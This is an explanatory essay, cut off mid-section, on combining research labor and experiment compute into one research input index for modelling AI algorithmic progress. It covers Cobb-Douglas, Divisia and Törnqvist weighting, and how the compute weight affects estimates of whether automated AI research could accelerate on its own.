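# Combining Research Labor and Experiment Compute into One Measure of AI Research Input

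## Why labor and compute have to be combined, and what a research input index measures

AI research requires both labor and compute. Labor is the cognitive work of researchers and engineers, and lately of AI systems that do parts of the same work. Compute is the computing time used for experiments, which are needed because most ideas for training a better model have to be tested on real hardware before anyone knows whether they help. People who model the pace of AI progress usually want a single measure of how much research is going on, so they combine all the inputs at a given time into a research input index, R. Different ways of building this index give quite different results.

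The choice of measure matters because computing capacity has grown faster than staff at the leading companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grew 2x per year at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at DeepMind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about a 17-fold rise in two years, while a staff that doubles yearly grows 4-fold. OpenAI's research effort therefore grew 4-fold if only people count, 17-fold if only compute counts, and a little over 8-fold by the geometric mean of the two.

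The 17-fold figure overstates the growth of research compute because the same chips also serve ChatGPT's users. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. Spending reports for 2024 compiled by Epoch AI imply a share of about three quarters. Applying those shares to the year-end fleets gives roughly threefold growth in research compute during 2025, which is still much faster than the growth in staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that staff and experiment compute both triple every year across the field. When two inputs grow at the same rate, their weights don't affect the growth of the combined measure.

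### The idea-production equation

R matters because of the equation it goes into. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to growth models of the time in which a larger research sector meant permanently faster growth, a prediction at odds with the record of industrialized economies. He proposed a modified model. Its equation for the production of ideas is now the standard starting point for work on AI software progress, for instance in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

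dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of AI performance, relative to a base year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic measure of prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose from 1 to 700 on that measure. The left side, dA/dt, is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.

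On the right, θ is a constant that makes the units agree. The term A^φ represents the effect of past discoveries, which can speed up research by providing tools or slow it down because they cannot be made again. Each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last if φ is below 1, and easier if φ is above 1. The exponent λ applies to research input and is at most 1. Ten teams working at once will duplicate some of each other's work and sometimes wait for results from other teams, so progress speeds up by less than the increase in input, which is called the parallelization penalty. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the research input.

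Other papers write the exponent on A as 1−β, where β is 1−φ. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ · A^(−β) · R^λ, so β measures how fast the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5 and a lab's efficiency quadruples, the same research input produces half the growth rate. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, which is how most people estimate it.

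That estimate needs a series for R, and studies have often used whatever data was available. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated the ratio for the chess engine Stockfish using the number of test runs on proposed changes as the input, and got 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver, the same project used the number of authors publishing relevant work, and every median estimate was above 1, though not significantly. None of these series counts both people and experiments, but the fields differ in too many respects to attribute the gap between the estimates to the choice of input.

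### What counts as labor and what counts as compute

Research labor (L) is the cognitive work of research, whether people or AI systems do it. A researcher who designs a change to a model, writes the test for it and fixes the bug that spoiled the first run supplies L. Headcount is a poor measure of L because it can include staff who don't do research. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not appear in the figures for its AI division. Whitfill and Wu had staff numbers that combined research with operations and product work, so they had to assume that the proportions stayed constant.

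Experiment compute (E) is computing used to test research ideas, such as a series of small training runs to find out whether a new design keeps its advantage as models get larger. Training compute, by contrast, is the computing used for the final run of a model the company means to release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Of the approximately $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, Epoch AI attributes roughly $500 million to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other work. Experiment compute can rise even when training compute falls. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total, including experiments.

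Another category of compute is inference for research, which runs AI systems that do research work. An agent that repairs a training script overnight uses chips but supplies labor. This category was negligible until recently. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The ratio of 3.1 does not imply that L had quadrupled, because an agent-workday measures running time, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention.

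Whitfill and Wu count the compute that runs AI researchers as labor. If an AI system can perfectly replace a human researcher, then L = H + A·K/c, where H is human labor, A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the inference compute used for research, and c is the effective compute needed to run one AI researcher. L rises with A because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The formula assumes that algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training also reduce the compute needed to run the model, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues instead treat K as a third input to R, alongside human labor and experiment compute (E). Both approaches keep K out of E because a chip running an AI researcher is not running an experiment at that moment.

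### Elasticities and returns to scale

An output elasticity is the percentage rise in research input R when one of the inputs that produce it rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If a lab adds 1 percent to its experiment compute E without hiring anyone, and its research input rises by 0.4 percent, the output elasticity of compute is 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4 however much compute the lab adds, doubling E multiplies R by 2^0.4, or about 1.32.

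Constant returns to scale means that doubling every input doubles R. The output elasticities then add up to one, so if a lab's elasticity of compute is 0.4, its elasticity of labor must be 0.6. A two-input index therefore needs only one weight, γ for compute, because the weight for labor is 1−γ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far a lab shifts from one input toward the other when their relative price changes. It is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose a lab spends half its budget on people and half on experiments, has 10 units of compute per researcher, and then sees wages double relative to the price of compute.

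| σ | Compute per researcher afterwards | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 59% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 33% |

Two inputs are complements if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, and substitutes if it is above 1. When a complement becomes more expensive, a lab keeps buying it because it cannot do much without it. It is disputed whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes in AI research. Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each side: more thought can replace some experiments, through better designs and better choices of what to test, but an idea eventually has to pass a test that needs a lot of compute.

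The output elasticity of labor is easy to confuse with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the number of researchers rises by one percent. σ determines how that percentage changes as labor grows much more than compute.

### A number without a unit

Research input, R, is an unobserved quantity that modelers place between payroll and chip-hours, which are recorded, and algorithmic efficiency, which is recorded less directly. R has no natural unit. If every value of R is multiplied by ten and θ is divided by 10^λ, the equation yields exactly the same progress. A value of 50 for R in 2024 is therefore meaningful only relative to its value at another time, for example if R has tripled since then.

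Even the tripling depends on a convention. Suppose one modeler uses an index that quadruples when labor and compute both double, with λ at 0.4, and another uses an index that doubles, with λ at 0.8. Both get the same rise in the speed of progress, since 4^0.4 equals 2^0.8. Only the product of the index's returns to scale and λ affects the result, so Cunningham and colleagues adopt constant returns without losing generality. A value of λ taken from one paper is therefore of little use in another until one has checked how each paper scales its R.

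Using a single R is more than bookkeeping, because it assumes that people, AI systems and experiments all interact with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and accept it because it lets them use the history of human research to learn something about research done by machines. If AI researchers ran out of discoveries sooner than human researchers, a single index would not show it.

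### When progress speeds up by itself

Much of the interest in R comes from the question of whether AI systems that improve AI could set off an acceleration that needs no further growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues state the general test in terms of the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. This is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by one percent and all outside inputs are held constant, counting every route by which A affects dA/dt. If it exceeds 1, new improvements grow faster than the stock of old ones, so the growth rate keeps rising. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, the growth rate falls.

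In the idea-production equation there are two routes. One is direct, through A^φ. The other passes through labor, as better algorithms mean more or cheaper AI researchers, who add to R, which adds to dA/dt. Elasticities multiply along a route and add across routes, so the test becomes

φ + λ × (elasticity of R to L) × (elasticity of L to A) > 1

Once AI systems do all the research labor on a constant stock of chips, the last factor is 1, because a one percent gain in efficiency runs one percent more researchers. Whether progress accelerates then depends, for given φ and λ, on the elasticity of R with respect to labor. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates if labor is the only input to research. If half the weight belongs to experiment compute, which does not grow in this scenario, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows down. The break-even elasticity is 0.75, which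 makes the sum 1. Epoch AI warned that its own model, which had cognitive labor as the sole input, overstates the case for a runaway if experiments also matter.

The index also affects the estimated returns to research. As a crude illustration, suppose that A triples each year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use, and that OpenAI's staff and total compute represent the whole field's inputs. Measured by staff alone, the returns are about 1.6, above the threshold of 1 that applies when labor is the only input. With equal weights on labor and compute, R has grown faster, so the same progress implies returns of only about 1.04. Because labor carries half the weight, only half of these returns, or 0.52, counts toward the threshold of 1. Including compute therefore lowers both the estimated returns and the part of them that automation can achieve.

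Cunningham and colleagues have tried a rough version of the test with real numbers. Measuring capability in points on Epoch AI's composite index of benchmark scores, they find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research input by at least 15 percent. Even a generous reading of what Anthropic's engineers report gives about 9 percent per point since early 2025, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that figure to be rising. The 15 percent threshold assumes that R has been tripling yearly. If R had quadrupled yearly instead, the threshold would be about 19 percent.

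They also observe that this test requires only today's elasticity, which one might measure without knowing the full function that turns people, machines and experiments into progress. That holds for the present, but elasticities shift as inputs grow out of proportion, so predicting what happens when labor grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed requires a formula. A Cobb-Douglas index multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a fixed exponent. Divisia and Törnqvist indices weight the growth of each input by its current share of research spending, so the weights can change over time. A CES (constant elasticity of substitution) index lets the modeler choose the elasticity, σ. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1, and any σ below 1 limits how much labor can add by itself.

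## Cobb-Douglas weights on labor and experiment compute

With experiment compute and labor as its inputs, a Cobb-Douglas index has the formula:

R = E^γ · L^(1−γ)

The exponents are the output elasticities of the two inputs, and they add up to one under constant returns to scale. The mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas published the form in 1928 to relate American manufacturing output to workers and capital, as Miller (2008) recounts in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, a survey for the US Congressional Budget Office. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth form:

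g_R = γ·g_E + (1−γ)·g_L

R's growth rate is therefore a weighted average of its inputs' growth rates. These rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

The labor weight, 1−γ, determines how much R grows when only labor increases. If experiment compute stays constant, ten times the labor multiplies R by 10^(1−γ), which is 2.15 at a labor weight of 1/3 and about 4 at 0.6. Each further tenfold increase multiplies R by the same factor. Doubling R through labor alone takes eight times the labor at a weight of 1/3 and a little over three times at 0.6.

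### Where the published weights come from

Compute weights in the literature range from 0.2 to almost 0.9. They are based on spending data or judgment, and none was estimated by changing a lab's research labor or experiment compute while holding the other fixed.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated OpenAI's compute weight at about 2/3. They used the standard economic result that an input's share of spending equals its output elasticity in competitive markets. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59 percent. This research compute is a narrower category than the $5 billion of research and development compute in Epoch AI's figures. When Ho and Whitfill restricted salaries to research staff, added equity pay and counted a broader range of research and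 development, compute's share rose to about 75 percent. Their estimate is the midpoint of the two shares.

A calculation in an online forum discussion uses a compute weight of 0.4, taken from estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

Thomas Kwa gives compute more weight than either in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a forecasting model from February 2026. METR is an organization that evaluates AI systems. With Kwa's symbols translated, the model is

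dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^a · E^z · A^(1−β)

L is human labor and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the labor on each rises by a factor of 1/(1−f). The model has a single compute series, which takes the place of E here.

Kwa lets the sum of the exponents, a + z, range from 0.8 to 1. A sum below one still fits the same framework, because raising R to the power λ gives E^(λγ)·L^(λ(1−γ)). The sum a + z is therefore the parallelization penalty λ, and the labor weight is a/(a + z). Kwa puts that weight between 0.12 and 0.35, which makes the compute weight 0.65 to 0.88, and describes the ranges as educated guesses based on other forecasting models and on asking around. When AI can do 99 percent of tasks, people put a hundred times as much labor into each remaining task, which raises R only 1.7-fold at the lowest labor weight and 5-fold at the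 highest.

When the weights are based on American research as a whole, the labor weight is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set it at 0.7, based on National Science Foundation figures for labor's share of research and development costs. They study technological progress in general, so the other 0.3 covers physical labor and capital such as lab equipment. The weight appears in a footnote that corrects their main model, in which cognitive labor is the only input. With λ at 0.75, a tenfold speedup takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the research input. If only cognitive labor grows, at a weight of 0.7 it must grow 80-fold, which is 3.73 times as much as in the main model. The correction is this small only because the labor weight is high; at Ho and Whitfill's labor weight of 1/3, the same speedup would take 10,000 times the labor.

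*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) applies a Cobb-Douglas formula to AI itself, with weights of 0.2 on computing and 0.8 on labor. The 0.8 is the share of value added that US research and development organizations pay to their employees. The remaining 0.2, which includes the return on buildings and equipment, is all attributed to computing. OpenAI's budget differs greatly from that average, since it spends more on research compute than on salaries.

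### Labor only and compute only

An index that counts only people is a Cobb-Douglas index with γ = 0. So is one that counts only AI researchers, as in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In that model all the compute devoted to self-improvement supplies labor, and the quantity of labor is K·A, the compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. Putting this into the idea-production equation gives

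dA/dt = θ · K^λ · A^(1−β+λ)

With K constant, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. But leaving out experiments biases the result upward, because giving experiment compute a weight of γ would lower the exponent on A to 1−β+λ(1−γ).

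At the other extreme, γ = 1, experiment compute is the only input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) chose this weight in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to forecast the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. They acknowledge that the choice is contestable, but defend it because compute may well be the main bottleneck and because it simplifies the mathematics. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length. The choice also rules out a runaway driven by software alone, since no amount of AI labor changes R. They note this and limit the model to the period before any such runaway begins, so its forecasts are not evidence against one.

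An appendix to the paper adds human researchers through a Cobb-Douglas index. With this index, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. The appendix gives labor a weight of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, but in their work 0.67 is the weight on compute. Correcting labor's weight to 1/3 would bring the result only slightly closer to 50 percent, because compute also raises task length directly, through larger training runs, and because staff have grown more slowly than compute.

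### The weight counts twice

The compute weight affects the test for self-sustaining acceleration twice. It first enters the estimated returns to research effort, through the past growth of R:

λ/β = g_A / (γ·g_E + (1−γ)·g_L)

The weight on labor, 1−γ, determines how much of the returns to research, λ/β, remains when only labor grows. When AI systems do all the research labor and the stock of chips stays constant, progress accelerates only if (1−γ)·λ/β is greater than 1.

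Ho and Whitfill estimated that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3 per year (3.7-fold annually) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). For algorithmic efficiency they used 1.1 (threefold), based on studies of language models. If headcount is the only input, returns are 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, which is above the threshold. With a compute weight of 2/3, R grew at 1.15, so returns are 0.96. Multiplying by the labor weight of 1/3 gives returns of 0.32 for labor alone.

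Including compute in the index cuts the relevant number to about a quarter. Faster growth in measured input reduces it by a factor of 1.35, and the discount for holding compute constant reduces it by a factor of 3. The results below apply the other weights to the same growth rates.

| Compute weight γ | Growth rate of R | Returns to all research input | Returns to labor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labor only) | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
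| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 2/3 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.88 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 1 (compute only) | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0 |

The last column falls below 1 once γ exceeds about 0.16. Every published nonzero weight on compute is higher, though 0.2 is close. Ho and Whitfill's range for the compute share, 59 to 75 percent, gives returns to labor alone of 0.40 to 0.23.

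A higher compute weight lowers the estimated returns in this example because OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff. It would have raised the estimate if staff had grown faster. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, inputs and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year, so returns are 1 at any weight. The discount still applies, so the returns to labor alone are 1−γ, which is below the threshold for any positive compute weight.

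The estimates depend as much on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list growth estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training stage of small models, to tenfold a year, for all the techniques that go into a model. With tenfold progress and OpenAI's input growth, returns to labor alone are 0.67 at a compute weight of 2/3 and 1.34 at a weight of 0.4. Both weights have been published, and in this case the model predicts a runaway only at 0.4.

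The forum calculation shows the same sensitivity. It assumes that compute grew fourfold a year, labor 1.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. With a compute weight of 0.4, total returns are 1.5 and returns to labor alone are 0.9, just short of the threshold. If efficiency grew fourfold instead, the labor figure would be 0.99. A later reply suggested that the useful output of AI labor rises with the square of algorithmic efficiency, which would double the 0.9 to 1.8. Raising the compute weight from 0.4 to 2/3 would lower that 1.8 to 0.77.

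Errors in measuring R affect all these results. As Ho and Whitfill note, OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities and other companies. If inputs there grew more slowly, the true R grew more slowly and returns are higher than 0.96. Only a large correction would change the conclusion. For labor alone to reach the threshold at a compute weight of 2/3, R would have to have grown about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. Returns could also be lower than 0.96, because dividing one growth rate by another gives the right answer only when growth is steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that this method probably overstates returns substantially for computer chess, the field of software with the best data.

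The weight matters much less when both inputs keep growing. In METR's model, human staff double every year until 2029 and compute grows 2.6-fold, while automation multiplies the labor available for each remaining task. Varying the labor weight between 0.12 and 0.35 hardly changes the year in which AI can do 99 percent of research tasks. Kwa explains that because labor and compute both grow quickly, R does too, whichever gets more weight. This result therefore cannot be applied to a scenario in which chips stay constant.

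### Constant weights and no ceiling

A Cobb-Douglas index has the same weights at every ratio of compute to labor. One percent more labor adds (1−γ) percent to R whether each researcher has a thousand chips or a thousandth of a chip. If the labor weight is 1/3 and experiment compute is fixed, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies R by 10 and a millionfold increase multiplies it by 100. Each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but R has no upper limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson 2025) therefore lists the maximum speed of software progress on constant compute as infinite under Cobb-Douglas and finite when the inputs are complements.

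Constant weights are a reasonable approximation if the ratio of the inputs changes little. By Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, OpenAI's compute per employee rose about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly fourfold in three years. Automating research labor while the stock of chips stays constant would instead lower compute per researcher, possibly by a factor of thousands or millions. Even weights that were exactly right for 2022 to 2025 might be far off after such a change.

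Some modelers reject Cobb-Douglas because it has no ceiling, and use a CES index with σ below 1 instead. One of them told Kwa it was implausible that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress with a constant staff. Kwa disagrees, arguing that developers with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and could then develop algorithms in months that would otherwise take billions of years. Kwa also argues that the choice of formula has little effect on the forecast, because the effective ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. The second argument is more persuasive for Kwa's forecast, but it doesn't support using Cobb-Douglas when labor grows a millionfold.

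If research follows a Cobb-Douglas formula with constant weights, a lab that minimizes its costs spends the same share of its budget on compute however cheap chips become. Ho and Whitfill's method also assumes a constant share, since it applies a weight derived from the 2024 budget to growth over several years. If a modeler finds that the share is changing, the main alternative is a Divisia or Törnqvist index, which updates the weights from spending.

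### Why a good fit does not confirm the formula

Douglas and Verstyuk's model fit well when they compared it with annual numbers of AI papers and patents, chess ratings, language and image benchmarks, and their own index of progress across thousands of benchmarks. R², the fraction of the variation in a series that a model accounts for, was between 0.66 and 0.93. They had set the weights in advance from payroll data and adjusted only the overall level of each curve, so they did not tune γ to get this fit.

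Still, R² is a weak test for series that all rise over time. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full period, while the benchmark index doubled about every three years over a shorter, more recent period. Yet the same weights give an R² of 0.88 for papers and 0.73 for the benchmark index. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that their computing series may grow too slowly in recent years because they assume that AI uses a constant fraction of all computing. As a sign that this fraction has risen, they note that Nvidia's revenue grew from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

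That possible correction shows how hard it is to determine the weight from growth data. Compute contributes γ·g_E to the growth of R. A compute series that doubles every two years with a weight of 0.4 contributes as much as one that doubles every year with a weight of 0.2. An error in measured compute growth can therefore be mistaken for a difference in the weight.

Even perfect data would not determine γ if both inputs grew at steady rates. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, R grows steadily at every value of γ, at 0.85 if only labor counts, 1.3 if only compute counts, and between the two otherwise. For each γ, some value of λ/β reproduces the growth of algorithmic efficiency exactly. So all the rows in the table above fit the past equally well, but their predictions for labor alone range from a runaway to no effect.

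Economists have had this problem before. Miller describes Fraser's reexamination of five early studies that seemed to show an excellent Cobb-Douglas fit. Once Fraser allowed for a time trend, the remaining movements in the data were so closely correlated that the estimated weights could be quite imprecise.

Simulations provide stronger evidence, because the person running them knows the true relationship. Fisher simulated economies in which no aggregate formula of this kind could exist, yet Cobb-Douglas fitted the results almost perfectly. Shaikh fitted it to made-up data that spelled HUMBUG when plotted and still got an extremely high R². Nelson and Winter's simulation is especially relevant to AI research. Its firms used capital and labor only in fixed proportions, so an extra worker without matching equipment added nothing, and the elasticity of substitution was zero. Cobb-Douglas still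 described the firms' combined output very well. If AI labs were similar, a modeler could find a good Cobb-Douglas fit and wrongly conclude that labor alone could raise research input without limit.

Miller attributes much of this success to accounting. An economy's output in dollars equals wages plus payments to the owners of capital, whatever its technology. Output growth therefore equals the growth of labor and capital, weighted by their shares of income, plus the growth of wages and returns on capital, weighted the same way. If the shares are constant, the labor and capital terms are identical to Cobb-Douglas written in growth rates, and a smooth rise in wages looks like technical progress. This explanation does not apply directly to AI research, where modelers measure output as algorithmic efficiency rather than as a sum of payments, but the problem of inputs that rise together still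 does.

When the ratio of two inputs and their shares of spending change, the cause may be how easily one input substitutes for the other, or it may be technology that has made one input more productive. Miller reports that nobody can tell these causes apart from such data without making assumptions about the technology. Work by Antràs indicates that one common assumption, that progress leaves the relative productivity of the inputs unchanged, biases estimates of σ toward 1, the Cobb-Douglas value. This assumption is likely to fail in AI research, because coding agents make each researcher more productive and better small-scale tests make each chip-hour more informative. Researchers cannot use a steady past trend to separate these changes from the weights, which is one reason Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets.

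## Divisia and Törnqvist indices weighted by cost shares

An input's share of spending equals its output elasticity, a result that Ho and Whitfill applied to OpenAI's budget. Divisia and Törnqvist indices can therefore take their weights from a lab's accounts at each date.

### Why a cost share equals an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues derive this equality by assuming that the lab gets its research input at the lowest possible cost and that research has constant returns to scale. Let w be the cost of a unit of labor and p the price of a unit of experiment compute. The lab chooses L and E to minimize its spending, wL + pE, while reaching a target level of R.

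At the minimum, the last dollar spent on labor adds as much to R as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and reach the target more cheaply. Each input's price is therefore proportional to what one more unit of it adds to R:

w = μ · ∂R/∂L and p = μ · ∂R/∂E

Here μ is the cost of one more unit of R. Multiplying each equation by the quantity of the input gives the spending on that input, so compute's share of total spending, S_E, is

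S_E = pE / (wL + pE) = (∂R/∂E · E) / (∂R/∂L · L + ∂R/∂E · E)

The factor μ cancels out, and under constant returns the denominator equals R by Euler's theorem. S_E is therefore (∂R/∂E) · (E/R), the output elasticity of compute. The same steps show that labor's share, S_L, is the output elasticity of labor.

Suppose a lab spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on experiments. One percent more labor costs $0.4 million, and one percent more compute costs $0.6 million. Since an extra dollar adds the same amount to R whether it is spent on labor or compute, the extra compute raises R by 1.5 times as much as the extra labor. Under constant returns, the two increases together raise R by 1 percent, so compute contributes 0.6 percent and labor 0.4 percent.

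Without constant returns, the shares would show only the relative size of the elasticities. For example, elasticities of 0.48 and 0.32, which add up to 0.8, would produce the same 60–40 split. Labs may also fail to minimize costs, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that the shares would still reflect what a lab believes each input contributes.

The growth rate of R follows from the chain rule. The change in R per unit of time is ∂R/∂L · dL/dt plus ∂R/∂E · dE/dt. Dividing by R turns each slope into an elasticity and each change into a growth rate, and the elasticities equal the cost shares, so

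g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E

This is the growth form of Cobb-Douglas with γ equal to S_E, except that γ can now take a different value at every date.

A modeler can measure past growth without knowing the elasticity of substitution, σ, which does not appear in the derivation. σ describes how the slopes ∂R/∂L and ∂R/∂E change when the lab changes its mix of inputs. For every mix the lab actually used, the modeler can infer the relative slopes from the prices the lab paid.

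### The two formulas

Adding up the growth rates over time gives the Divisia index:

ln(R_T/R_0) = ∫₀ᵀ [S_L(t)·g_L(t) + S_E(t)·g_E(t)] dt

The French economist François Divisia published the Divisia index in the 1920s. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (Diewert, 1988) recounts that he wrote total spending as the sum of prices times quantities and differentiated it with respect to time. The terms containing changes in quantities became the quantity index, and those containing changes in prices became the price index. The English economist T. L. Bennet had published almost the same derivation in 1920. Both derivations were pure accounting and assumed nothing about what buyers were trying to achieve.

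Robert Solow linked these indices to production in 1957, when he separated American growth into a part due to more labor and capital and a remainder due to technical change. He used income shares as the weights, assuming that each input is paid what it adds to output. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, then applied Divisia indices to all inputs and outputs. They argued that most of the remainder came from measurement errors, and that it would be negligible if inputs and outputs were measured accurately.

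Accounts come once a year or once a quarter, so nobody can calculate a Divisia index exactly. The Törnqvist index, named after the Finnish statistician Leo Törnqvist, approximates it by averaging the shares at two dates:

ln(R₁/R₀) = ½(S_L0 + S_L1)·ln(L₁/L₀) + ½(S_E0 + S_E1)·ln(E₁/E₀)

For a longer series, a modeler calculates the index for each pair of neighboring dates and multiplies the results, which economists call chaining.

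### An example with moving shares

Consider an invented lab whose spending moves toward compute over two years.

| | First date | Second date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Annual cost per researcher | $500,000 | $625,000 | 1.25 |
| Experiment compute (chip-years) | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Price per chip-year | $10,000 | $7,500 | 0.75 |
| Spending on labor | $50 million | $125 million | 2.5 |
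| Spending on compute | $50 million | $375 million | 7.5 |
| Compute's share of spending | 50% | 75% | |

The average compute share is 0.625, so the Törnqvist index multiplies R by 2^0.375 · 10^0.625, or 5.47. A Cobb-Douglas index gives a lower figure with the first date's weights and a higher one with the second date's. The last column shows the returns to research effort, λ/β, that each index implies if algorithmic efficiency rose ninefold over the two years.

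| Compute weight | Growth of R | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (first date) | 4.47-fold | 1.47 |
| 0.625 (average) | 5.47-fold | 1.29 |
| 0.75 (second date) | 6.69-fold | 1.16 |

The choice between fixed and moving weights has a larger effect on the returns to labor alone, which depend on labor's weight at the time of the forecast. With weights fixed at the first date, those returns are half of 1.47, or 0.73. Moving weights use the average share for past growth but the latest share for the forecast. Labor's latest share is 25 percent, so the returns to labor alone are a quarter of 1.29, or 0.32.

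### Exact and superlative indices

Averaging the shares at two dates may look arbitrary, but there is a function for which it gives precisely the right answer. Under constant returns, labor's share is 1 − S_E, so the growth equation becomes

g_R = g_L + S_E·(g_E − g_L)

The growth of R is therefore the growth of labor plus the area under a curve that plots compute's share against the logarithm of compute per researcher. If the curve is a straight line, the area under it equals its width times the average of its heights at the two ends, which gives the Törnqvist formula.

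The function with a straight line is the translog. Writing x for ln(E/L), and leaving out a constant, it is

ln R = ln L + γ₀·x + ½·b·x²

Compute's share is then γ₀ + b·x. In the Cobb-Douglas case, b is zero and the share never changes. As compute per researcher grows, compute's share rises if the inputs are substitutes (b is positive) and falls if they are complements (b is negative). The Törnqvist formula can be calculated without knowing γ₀ or b, because the observed shares already reflect them.

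Economists call an index formula exact for a function if it reproduces the function's true change whenever the buyer chooses inputs optimally. Diewert traces such results to a 1926 paper by Konüs and Byushgens. They showed that a geometric average with constant spending shares as weights is exact for Cobb-Douglas, and that averages based on a fixed basket are exact when buyers cannot substitute at all. Each formula is correct for only one value of σ.

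In 1976 Diewert defined an index as superlative if it is exact for a flexible function, one that can match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth function with constant returns at a given point. The Törnqvist index is superlative because it is exact for the translog, which is flexible. The Fisher index is also superlative. It is the geometric mean of a measure that values the inputs at old prices and one that values them at new prices. In the example, R grows 6-fold at the first date's prices and 5-fold at the second date's, so the Fisher index gives √30, or 5.48, almost the same as the Törnqvist figure of 5.47.

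A CES function provides a further check on the Törnqvist index. If the lab's technology did not change, the example's prices and quantities fit a CES function with σ of about 3.1, for which the true growth of R is 5.52-fold. The Törnqvist index is within 1 percent of this figure without using σ, even though compute grew tenfold.

The IMF advises in its guidance on price indices that the choice among the Fisher, Törnqvist and Walsh formulas generally makes little difference in practice. But Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, cites work by Hill in which growth estimates from US data depended considerably on which member of the wider superlative family was used, although Hill compared distant years directly and did not chain the results.

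### Deflating research spending

A modeler can also calculate the growth of R from total research spending and input prices. Spending rises because the lab buys more inputs or because their prices rise. Cunningham and colleagues split its growth rate into these two parts:

g_spend = (S_L·g_w + S_E·g_p) + (S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E)

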